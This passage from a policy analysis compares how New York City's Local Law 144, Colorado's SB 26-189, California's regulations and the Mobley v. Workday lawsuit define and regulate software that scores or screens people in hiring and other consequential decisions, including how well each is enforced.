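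Whether the rule covers a score also depends on the number of criteria. It covers a score weighted at 20 percent beside eight other criteria at 10 percent each, but not one weighted at 45 percent beside an interview at 55 percent. An employer could also buy two scores from the same vendor, one for skills and one for "fit", and weight each at 30 percent beside an interview at 40 percent. Software would then supply 60 percent of the total, yet neither score would outweigh the interview. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the two scores would be considered together, but New York's rule has no similar provision.

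A regulator could interpret "weighted" as referring to a score's actual effect rather than its percentage in the employer's formula, and the rule doesn't settle which is meant. Using the actual effect would cover the 88 percent case, but employers would have to measure that effect to know whether they needed an audit, and the main advantage of comparing weights is that it requires no measurement. Many recruiters also have no weights to compare, because they look at the score, read the file and decide without a formula.

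The rule works better for cutoff scores. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 70 relies on the score alone at that stage. The city's example shows that the law covers such screening early in the process, even if people make the final choice.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The employer determines whether the law covers a tool, because it sets the weights of the hiring criteria and the vendor generally doesn't know them. Two employers can buy the same product and only one of them be covered. An applicant to both would get a published audit from one and nothing from the other, as Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*. The law puts duties only on employers and employment agencies. Whether a vendor can be liable for what its software does to applicants depends on other laws and on lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday*.

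An employer that concludes it is outside the law need not publish or file that conclusion. As a result, when an employer has no published audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is outside it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". To try to measure compliance, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results represent professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant jobs.

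| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. Audits were hard to find, so these counts are probably somewhat low. The researchers also emailed the employers, and the 26 replies revealed two audits they had missed. Searches by different people gave different totals. Fleischer-Black (*NYC AI Audit Law*) found five companies' results by mid-September 2023, although the Cornell team had already collected audits from 14 employers about a month after enforcement began.

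### Three explanations for the missing audits

Searches found no audit for 253 employers with jobs open in the city. The result would have been the same if none of them had scoring software, if all of them used it and gave it 30 percent of the weight, or if all of them were breaking the law. The explanation surely varies from employer to employer.

Perhaps few employers use tools that the law covers, but there is no reliable figure. Surveys suggest that recruiting software is widespread, but much of it schedules interviews or does other work that the law doesn't cover. Large employers, at least, have a strong reason to use some kind of software. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, about 29 per post, and needed "data analytics" to process them. Its comment appears on DCWP's web page for the rule, *Automated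 Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). It is unclear from the comment whether the software scored applicants.

The law may also have reduced use of these tools. One employer that replied to the researchers uses them elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. It therefore complies fully without an audit.

**Many employers consider themselves outside the definition.** Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the most direct evidence of self-exclusion, but the 23 include both employers that have no such software and employers that have it but consider its role too small. The few that replied may also differ from those that did not.

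Some employers seem to have misunderstood the test. The students found notices in which companies said that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers a tool whose score outweighs every other criterion. Another employer published its audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover the tool.

**Enforcement is weak.** An employer that knows the law applies may still decide it is cheaper to ignore it. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of violations costs at most $547,500. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with a ratio below 0.8 could help start one.

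Wright and colleagues have some evidence that employers make this calculation. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, so those clients cannot have thought they were outside the law. The interviews don't show how common declining to publish is, and the good ratios could also mean that employers with fair tools are more willing to publish.

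The three explanations also affect each other. Weak enforcement encourages readings of the definition that favor the employer, because an employer with a doubtful case has little reason to be cautious if nobody is likely to check. Even a perfect count of published audits could not separate the effect of weak enforcement from the effect of the definition.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,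 NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The auditors also checked the department's review of 32 companies, which had found one problem. They found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, some of which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who carried them out and the way companies had posted the results. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved.

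All 32 companies had published audits, and the department took them from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the department did not look hard at the employers that had come forward, but it does not cover employers that had decided the law did not apply to them. Applicants to those employers were also unlikely to complain, since they would not know that a tool had scored them or how much the score counted.

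The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it mostly waited for complaints and received few. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found. The first two steps would have done most to show which explanation is right.

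A better test would start with the vendors. The department could ask the main sellers of scoring software for a list of clients with jobs in the city, pick some at random, and ask each how it uses the score. This would exclude employers that don't use the software, and those selected would have to show how much weight they give the score. It isn't clear that the city can force a vendor based elsewhere to hand over its client list, but it does have jurisdiction over the employers.

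### The case for a narrow rule

Employers and vendors have several reasons to want a narrow test. The first is that each extra tool it covers requires ten days' notice and a yearly audit. NYU Langone objected that the notice period would leave urgent nursing and support jobs empty for longer, and it asked for a health care exemption. The department said that it had changed the draft definition "to ensure greater focus". Mike Fetzer, who also commented, wanted the city to go further and remove "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the law, so that it would concentrate on AI and machine learning.

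Burdens on software may also push employers back to worse methods. A commenter who gave only the name Tim described ordinary screening as a person glancing at a CV for ten seconds and following a gut feeling that nobody records or audits. The law requires figures for the software but not for the recruiters it might replace, so an applicant who reads an impact ratio of 0.85 has nothing to compare it with. Wright and colleagues agree that employers should report on human screening too.

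The narrow rule also gives employers an incentive to rely less on the score, which may be what the city wants. But given the arithmetic above, an employer can cut the score's official weight from 40 to 30 percent without changing most outcomes.

Cost is a better argument for lighter duties than for a narrow definition. The city could shorten the notice period for hospitals without excusing them from testing their software. The vendor's customers can already share much of the cost of an audit, because the rule lets them pool their data.

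Comparing weights gives predictable results for an employer that uses fixed weights, while broader phrases, such as Colorado's "materially influence", require a judgment about effects. But Wright and colleagues propose a definition that would be easier still to apply. It would cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a simplified score or ranking, however the vendor built it and whatever the employer says about its use. Employers and inspectors would only need to know what the software produces.

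That definition would also cover the manager's points table and scores that recruiters ignore. A yearly independent audit would be too much for a small firm with a spreadsheet, which would have too few applicants for the audit's figures to mean anything. Applicants would learn more from a short public notice listing the points.

### Stricter enforcement in 2026

The clearest change in 2026 has been in enforcement. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in the year, after the Comptroller's audit. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated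 hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine was also stressing the enforcement of existing laws at the time of the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI in October.

Accounts disagree about whether the department can investigate under Local Law 144 without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that it could not, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could but rarely did. The auditors are probably right, since the department's reply cited a lack of resources, not a lack of authority. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale.

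With those powers, an investigator could demand the formula from an employer that uses one and check whether the score outweighs the other criteria. If recruiters simply look at the score and decide, the employer has no formula to hand over. To apply the rule in that case, the department would need records of what recruiters did with the scores, which the law doesn't require employers to keep.

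## Colorado and California: how much influence is enough

New York City's rule compares the weight given to software's output with the weight given to other factors, but a recruiter who looks at a score and then decides hasn't assigned any weights. Colorado's legislature adopted a test that doesn't need weights and covers software if its output affected the decision. California's privacy regulator looks mainly at the person's role, and its rules don't apply if a competent human has reviewed the software's output. Companies must comply with both states' rules from 1 January 2027. A company that uses the same tool to hire in Denver and Los Angeles may therefore have to explain the software's role to rejected applicants in Denver but not in Los Angeles.

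### The act that never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on AI, SB 24-205. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about someone's job, loan or health care. Companies had a duty of care to reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination. They also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

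Colorado's definitions made "substantial factor" a lower bar than "material influence," although it sounds higher in ordinary English. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that under the 2024 act, an AI system was a substantial factor if it assisted with the decision and was capable of altering it. A hiring model would have met that test if recruiters consulted its scores, even if the scores had never changed a result.

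The word "AI" limited the act much more. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) reports that budget analysts assumed in 2024 that the act would not apply to any existing state computer system. Most systems that decide who qualifies for a benefit, and how much they get, follow legal requirements that people programmed into them. So the act counted decisions about government services as consequential but, on the analysts' reading, did not cover the software that made them. No court tested that reading, but it is a rare official statement of what a technical definition would leave out, and it describes the same kind of software as Robodebt.

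### Why the legislature replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act despite his concern that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he soon formed a working group to revise it. Businesses argued that the act was unworkable, would hold back innovation and would burden small companies most. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump singled out the Colorado act in an executive order against state AI laws. The AI company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law.

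The legislature then passed SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It repealed the 2024 act, which had never applied. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that no witness opposed the bill at the Senate committee's hearing. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition, and the state's technology and hospital associations supported it. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society and several labour groups wanted amendments.

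Civil liberties and disability groups supported a bill that removed the duty to prevent discrimination, probably because a weaker law looked better to them than one that might never apply. By then the attorney general had agreed to suspend enforcement of the old act, and the federal government was trying to help overturn it.

The new act dropped the impact assessments, risk management programmes and duty of care that supporters of the stronger act had wanted. An assessment could have helped an employer find a biased model before the model rejected anyone. Under the new act, applicants learn what part the software played only after they are rejected. State discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant has to bring the case.

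Colorado's new definition does not mention AI. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the drafters wanted to keep people from calling the legislation an AI law. Politics therefore seems to have shaped the functional definition at least as much as any theory of drafting did.

xAI's lawsuit could still delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the federal court's order, which bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers "any legislation replacing or amending" the 2024 act from the same session. xAI had until 11 June at the latest to file its request. If it did and the court has not ruled by January, nobody will be able to enforce the new act when it takes effect, because only the attorney general has that power.

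### From "computation" to "materially influence"

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to a tool that passes four tests:

1. The technology processes personal data and "uses computation" to generate output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual.
2. It is not on a list of excluded technologies.
3. The decision concerns education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services, and is not on a second list of exclusions.
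4. The output "materially influences" that decision.

The first test covers almost any software that handles information about people, whether it uses hand-written rules or trained models. It resembles Richardson's proposal for government software. Most of the narrowing happens at the fourth test, which has two parts. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses never count.

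The old test concerned what a system could do, which a vendor can judge from the design. The new test concerns what the output did, which is much harder to establish for one person. The employer that hid the score on half its files found that the score changed at least 60 decisions in every 1,000. On a strict reading, only people whose results changed are entitled to an account of the tool's role, but the trial cannot identify them.

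A looser reading avoids this problem. The legislature listed "scoring" and "ranking" as ways of affecting an outcome and added "meaningfully altering how" someone decides, so one can argue that a score affects the outcome once it becomes a real part of the process. That reading fits the rest of the act better, because an employer has to know within 30 days of a rejection whether it owes the applicant a disclosure.

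Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new act significantly narrower than the old one. Its duties are indeed narrower, and its role test is stricter. But the new act should cover a rule-based benefits system that the analysts thought the old one missed, so it is wider for the people such systems assess.

### How technology returns through the exclusions

A definition based on "computation" covers spell-checkers, so it needs exclusions. The act excludes 14 technologies from its definition of automated decision-making technology, including firewalls, web hosting, calculators and databases. The list also includes spreadsheets, if they "require human analysis" and use no machine learning, foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or large language models.

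The first half of that condition is a role test and the second half is a technical one. Applied to the hiring manager's points table, they give these results:

- If the spreadsheet rejects everyone below 70 by itself, it does not require human analysis, so the exclusion should not apply and the act covers it.
- If a recruiter reads the totals and decides, the exclusion applies even if the recruiter follows the totals every time.
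- If a programmer puts the same table into a small web application, it is no longer a spreadsheet, and the ordinary test of material influence applies.

The second and third results are hard to defend together, because the applicants get the same points and the same recruiter. The exclusion also leaves room for evasion. A vendor could train a model, round its weights and type them into a spreadsheet. One can argue that the spreadsheet "uses" machine learning because training produced the numbers, but a company that wanted to avoid the act could reasonably reply that nothing in the file learns or runs a model.

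The act also excludes tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a helpful carve-out for employers in its guide *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The exclusion would probably cover a language model that drafts a job description or a rubric, as in *Resume-ing Control*, even though the rubric affects every later comparison.

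Summaries of individual applicants are harder to classify. Suppose a model condenses a nurse's CV to three lines, one of which reads "limited evidence of leadership". The tool is judging the nurse as well as summarising the CV. The second list of exclusions exempts summaries only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. That condition would be pointless if the first list already exempted every summary. The better reading is therefore that a tool that characterises applicants is not "solely" summarising. However, a model that simply leaves out the nurse's year as a ward manager makes no inference and would probably stay exempt.

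Some entries on the second list only confirm the role test, which reassures businesses without reducing anyone's rights. Routine scheduling, for example, is excluded as long as it does not materially influence who is eligible or selected. The exclusion for fraud prevention has no such limit. If a bank closes someone's account because its fraud software flagged a payment, the act appears to give that customer no right to an explanation or a review, however much the flag influenced the decision.

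Protecting fraud controls makes sense because a detailed explanation could teach criminals how to avoid them. But the act already lets companies withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention programmes required by law. The legislature could have relied on a provision like that and still given the customer a notice and a human review.

The exclusion for general-purpose chatbots has two conditions. The chatbot must not have been contracted, advertised, configured or intended by a person for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit that use. The AI Policy Working Group's March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), lacked the words "by a person". Their addition matters because an employer is also a person. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five intends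 that use, so the vendor's policy should not protect the employer.

### The attorney general's two standards

Colorado's legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for public comment.

Both standards presume that an output that ranks, scores, recommends or sets a threshold materially influenced a decision if it concerns the person the decision is about, if the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what they saw, and if it is consistent with the outcome. A company can rebut this presumption with evidence. The standards differ over what counts as a minor factor and what evidence is enough.

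| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is too minor to count | Its impact is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It is not a "substantial factor" |
| If other factors weighed more | That alone does not make the output minor | The output may be minor if they played a significantly larger role |
| Examples of evidence against the presumption | The person recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied another documented cutoff | The person reviewed other substantial information, the outcome fits it, and the person had the authority and knowledge to decide |

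Standard 2 uses the phrase "substantial factor" again, but with something like its ordinary meaning. Suppose a software score counts for 30 percent of a total, and ratings of an interview and a work sample count for 35 percent each. The score would clearly be covered under Standard 1. Standard 2 doesn't specify whether the other factors count together or one by one, so the employer could add them up and argue that 70 percent is significantly more than 30. It could try the same argument with a score weighted at 40 percent, which New York's rule would cover.

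The Colorado Department of Law's first full draft of its rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes a sample disclosure for an applicant whose automated score had the same weight as the scores from the employer's interviewers. Equal weight is apparently enough influence, at least in that example.

The difference in evidence matters more. Standard 1 credits a reviewer for writing down a judgment before the score appears, and that record can show whether the reviewer deferred to the score or agreed with it independently. Standard 2 credits the reviewer's information, authority and knowledge. Kentucky's bail judges had all three, and something else in the file would usually have been consistent with their decisions. They could probably have rebutted the presumption under Standard 2, yet Albright found that a recommendation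 on the screen changed their decisions.

Byte Back (2026), a law blog, expected Standard 2 to make it easier for companies to argue that a tool is outside the act. The department chose that standard in an interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted by the US Chamber of Commerce. The draft kept the presumption and added, as grounds for rebutting it, consistently applied hard cutoffs and other evidence from the time of the decision.

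Crenshaw welcomed Standard 2 but criticised the presumption. It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so he thinks it confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. He is right that agreement does not show influence. But the presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the company has the records. If a careful reviewer's employer fails to rebut it, the employer owes the applicant a disclosure and a chance to ask for another review, which seems a small burden if such mistakes are occasional.

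Crenshaw also wanted the department to confirm that tools applying fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cutoffs, are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. That exclusion would bring back the gap in the 2024 act. The formulas behind Robodebt and the Idaho cuts had no discretion either, and both did serious harm. A person affected by a fixed rule can also make good use of an explanation, since a single wrong input may account for the result.

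The presumption works best for people whose files nobody opens. If a recruiter works down a ranked list and stops at file 90, the recruiter has reviewed the ranking, and the outcome for the applicant at position 600 is consistent with it, so the presumption should apply. The employer would struggle to rebut it even under Standard 2, because the recruiter reviewed no other information about that applicant.

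If a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the score favoured, the presumption does not apply to that applicant, although it may apply to the next one. An employer therefore has to sort its rejections afterwards into those the presumption covers and those it does not. The notice that the act requires before a decision is easier to give, because a prominent public notice is enough.

Consumer advocates still consider the draft rules too weak. EPIC submitted comments with two other groups on 26 October, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing that day that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The department must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but rules on material influence are optional. The department appears not to have published a final version of either by early December, so the choice of Standard 2 may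 not be final.

### Human review as a remedy

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can avoid the rules on automated decisions if an employee takes a real part in the decision. The Colorado legislature instead used human review to protect people after a decision. Someone rejected with the help of a covered tool may ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and may not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

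The statute does not exempt a tool merely because a person looked at the file first, so an employer cannot avoid the law by paying someone to click "approve". The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", however, and an employer with 5,000 rejected applicants will say that rereading their files is not. A review also helps an applicant very little once the employer has filled the job. It helps someone who has lost a recurring benefit more, because the agency can restore the payments.

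Standard 2 would weaken this arrangement, since a company could rebut the presumption by showing what its reviewer did before the decision. The standard's list of evidence is also shorter than the statute's definition of meaningful review. The reviewer must know the subject but need not understand the software's limitations, and the list does not mention defaulting to the software's output, although "independent" review implies something similar. A company could find it easier to avoid coverage by the act by using a reviewer than to satisfy the act's duty to provide one.

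The rules under Colorado's older privacy law, which lets people opt out of some automated profiling, instead distinguish "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. Companies must honour an opt-out in the first two cases and may refuse it in the third if they give the person certain information. Processing counts as "human reviewed" if the reviewer looks at the output without seriously considering it, so a company that adds a token reviewer must still honour the opt-out. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that SB 26-189 does not address how the two laws interact, and a large Colorado landlord may have to apply both to the same rental application.

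Enforcement will probably be light. A company can be fined up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give it 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless it violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needed two-fifths of a full-time position, mainly to write the rules. New York City's experience suggests that companies take light enforcement into account when it is unclear whether a law covers them.

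### California: three things a human must do

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, chose a much higher threshold. Its regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces a human if it uses the output to make the decision without human involvement. Involvement has three requirements:

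- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that meets all three is outside the regulations. The agency's earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. That would have put California close to Australia's new disclosure duty. The agency dropped the phrase in 2025 after businesses objected.

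The three requirements rule out the crudest evasion, since an employee who approves rejections without opening the files has analysed nothing, and one who must follow the score has no authority. On paper, the test requires more than Uber could prove about its two employees in Kraków, but it leaves out the software's effect on the reviewer. Most participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues would arguably have met the test, because they had the CVs, understood a simple recommendation and made the choice themselves. They still followed moderately biased advice almost exactly.

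CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and urged Colorado's attorney general to raise it. The California regulations also reach fewer organisations. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, broadly those that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no minimum size and includes nonprofits. It also covers insurance and government services, which California's regulations do not.

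Once a tool is covered, California's duties are in some respects heavier than Colorado's. Before using the tool, the business must tell people how the output feeds into the decision, whether it is the only factor, and what part a human plays. People can opt out unless the business offers an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. A business need not offer an opt-out for a hiring tool if it uses the tool solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant still gets the notice and can ask how the tool reached its output.

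### The same hiring tool under California's civil rights rules

Employers in California face a second definition, in regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. The state's Civil Rights Council, which writes the rules under California's employment discrimination law, issued them. They cover a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit, such as a job or a promotion, or "facilitates" a human decision about one. Adding a careful human reviewer therefore does not change whether the employer's tool is covered.

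This is one of the broadest role tests in any law on software, and employers can tolerate it because it adds few duties. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal. The regulations clarify that the prohibition applies when an employer uses software, treat testing for bias as relevant evidence, and require employers to keep the system's data for four years. This fits Richardson's advice to match the breadth of a definition to the burden the law imposes.

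The table compares the laws for an employer large enough to fall under California's privacy regulations.

| How the employer uses the tool | Colorado's act | California's privacy regulations | California's civil rights regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model rejects everyone below 70 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reads each file with the model's score and usually agrees with it | Presumed covered | Not covered if the recruiter meets the three requirements | Covered |
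| A recruiter reads the totals in a hand-typed points spreadsheet and decides | Excluded | Not covered if the recruiter meets the three requirements | Unclear |
| The spreadsheet rejects everyone below 70 | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |

In the second row, a Colorado applicant learns that software scored her, but a California applicant probably doesn't. Discrimination law protects the California applicant, and the employer has to keep the scores, but she has little reason to sue or ask for her score if she doesn't know about it.

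The third entry in the last column is unclear because the civil rights regulations also exclude spreadsheet software, as long as it does not itself make the decision. This exclusion can be read as exempting Excel itself but not a scoring formula that someone built in it, which would be the sensible result.

### Two ways to draft an exclusion

California's privacy regulations also have an exclusion list. The working group's March draft in Colorado listed the same tools in almost the same order, from web hosting and domain registration to calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but attached a different condition. California excludes the tools only if they do not replace human decision-making. This is the regulations' own role test, so a company can't avoid the regulations by choosing one file format over another. The list reassures businesses without changing the scope.

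Colorado's drafters used a different test in the spreadsheet exclusion than in the main definition. A spreadsheet can materially influence who gets a job and still be out of scope because it requires human analysis. If the legislature had excluded spreadsheets "unless they materially influence a consequential decision", harmless spreadsheets would still have been excluded.

One defense of the Colorado version is that it spares small firms the nuisance of sending even a short disclosure after every rejection. But it also helps a large lender that keeps a simple scorecard in a spreadsheet. An exemption for firms below a certain size would have helped small firms more directly.

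### What each threshold costs

California's threshold is cheaper for businesses because most of them can avoid the duties by having someone review the output properly. Supporters can also say that this gives companies a reason to employ competent reviewers. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's presumption seems to erase the incentive to have a person review the software's output.

The strength of California's incentive depends on the number of cases. A firm with 200 applicants needs about 17 hours to spend five minutes on each file, and may find that easier than writing notices. Doing the same for NYU Langone's 368,536 applications would take more than 30,000 hours, or about 15 full-time recruiters for a year. An employer of that size could accept the duties, or it could have a much smaller staff glance at each file and call that review. The high threshold therefore tempts companies to use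 nominal reviewers mostly in decisions about very large numbers of people, where software matters most. The agency could check how long the reviewers spent, but only after it had reason to suspect the company.

Under Colorado's threshold, companies have less to gain from a reviewer who doesn't read the files, but they must give notices about some tools that didn't change any decisions. They can try to avoid the law in other ways, by presenting a judgment as a summary or by keeping a score in a spreadsheet. An inspector can see these changes in the product itself, but would find it much harder to discover that a reviewer had stopped reading the files.

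## Mobley v. Workday: liability without a definition of AI

Colorado and California have both redrafted their definitions of the software their rules cover. Some lawyers think a law against unfair hiring needs no such definition. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether it results from a person's judgment, a spreadsheet or a neural network, so a rejected applicant can sue without proving that anything was AI. Casey and Lemley's advice to regulate verbs is consistent with this view. The main test of it is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco in which applicants are suing the company that supplied the screening software, not the employers that rejected them.

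### How a software company becomes an "agent"

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and that every employer rejected him. One job closely matched the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people because of race, age and disability.

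The federal statutes Mobley relies on bind employers. Workday was not his prospective employer, but the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that a company is an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews is such a function, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to Workday's software.

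Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Judge Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late, and also rejected it on the merits. At the hearing, she had described a vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would fail against an employer that didn't know. If vendors could not be liable as agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

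Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. Earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out. In *Spirt* (1982), the court held a benefits administrator liable as an agent for using mortality tables that led to higher pensions for men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. Lin thought that distinguishing between software and people in this way would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

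Other claims failed. Workday was not an "employment agency" because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. The surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice significantly disadvantages one group, regardless of intent.

### Whose criteria the software applies

Lin used a spreadsheet to explain why most software vendors are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the employer has discriminated, but the maker of the spreadsheet program has not, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. On Mobley's account, Workday's tools did more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way", recommending some candidates and rejecting others "through the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning".

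Lin's reasoning doesn't depend on that last phrase, although it seems to reintroduce a technical definition. The tables in *Spirt* were not AI, and the administrator was still an agent. A vendor that wrote a points table by hand and sold it to a hundred employers should therefore be in the same position as one that sold a trained model.

Lin's spreadsheet example counts against reading the agency theory as a broad role test, because the spreadsheet completely determines the outcome and its maker still isn't an agent. Her reference to software "participating in the decision-making process" can suggest that broader reading.

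| Tool | Does the software alone settle who is out? | Whose criteria does it apply? | Is the vendor an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet drops everyone over forty | Yes | The employer's | No |
| A vendor's model rates an applicant "low" and a recruiter decides | No | The vendor's | Yes, if the plaintiffs prove their allegations |
| A vendor's hand-written points table rejects everyone below 70 | Yes | The vendor's | Probably |

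So agency is only partly a role test. The software must contribute something to the decision, but the vendor's liability then depends on whose judgment the software supplies. Unlike a role test, which determines whether a law applies at all, agency determines who is liable besides the employer. Discrimination law already binds the employer in all three rows.

This suggests that a vendor might try to avoid liability by shipping its model as a table labeled a "template", having each customer click "accept", and then calling the criteria the customer's own. Rewriting the model as a table wouldn't help by itself. A court could fairly easily reject the claim that the criteria were the customer's if hundreds of customers had accepted the same defaults, but less easily if each had adjusted a few numbers.

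### The age collective

The federal law against age discrimination allows a collective action, in which people join a lawsuit by opting in. In May 2025, in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". Three things must be true of such a person:

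- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday's system rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday replied that it makes no recommendations, so the group had no members. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off or ignore it. Lin answered that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, and that someone with a "low" match could belong to the group. She told the two sides to work out between them whether someone with a "fair" match could too.

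In this order, Lin held that the applicants could try together to prove a disparate impact "regardless of the degree to which particular employers place weight on those recommendations", whereas New York City's audit duty depends on that weight. She also treated having to compete on unequal terms as the injury, so an applicant can ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they lost the job because of the score. This avoids the problem, under a strict reading of Colorado's act, of identifying whose result changed. Claims for money are harder because qualifications may matter.

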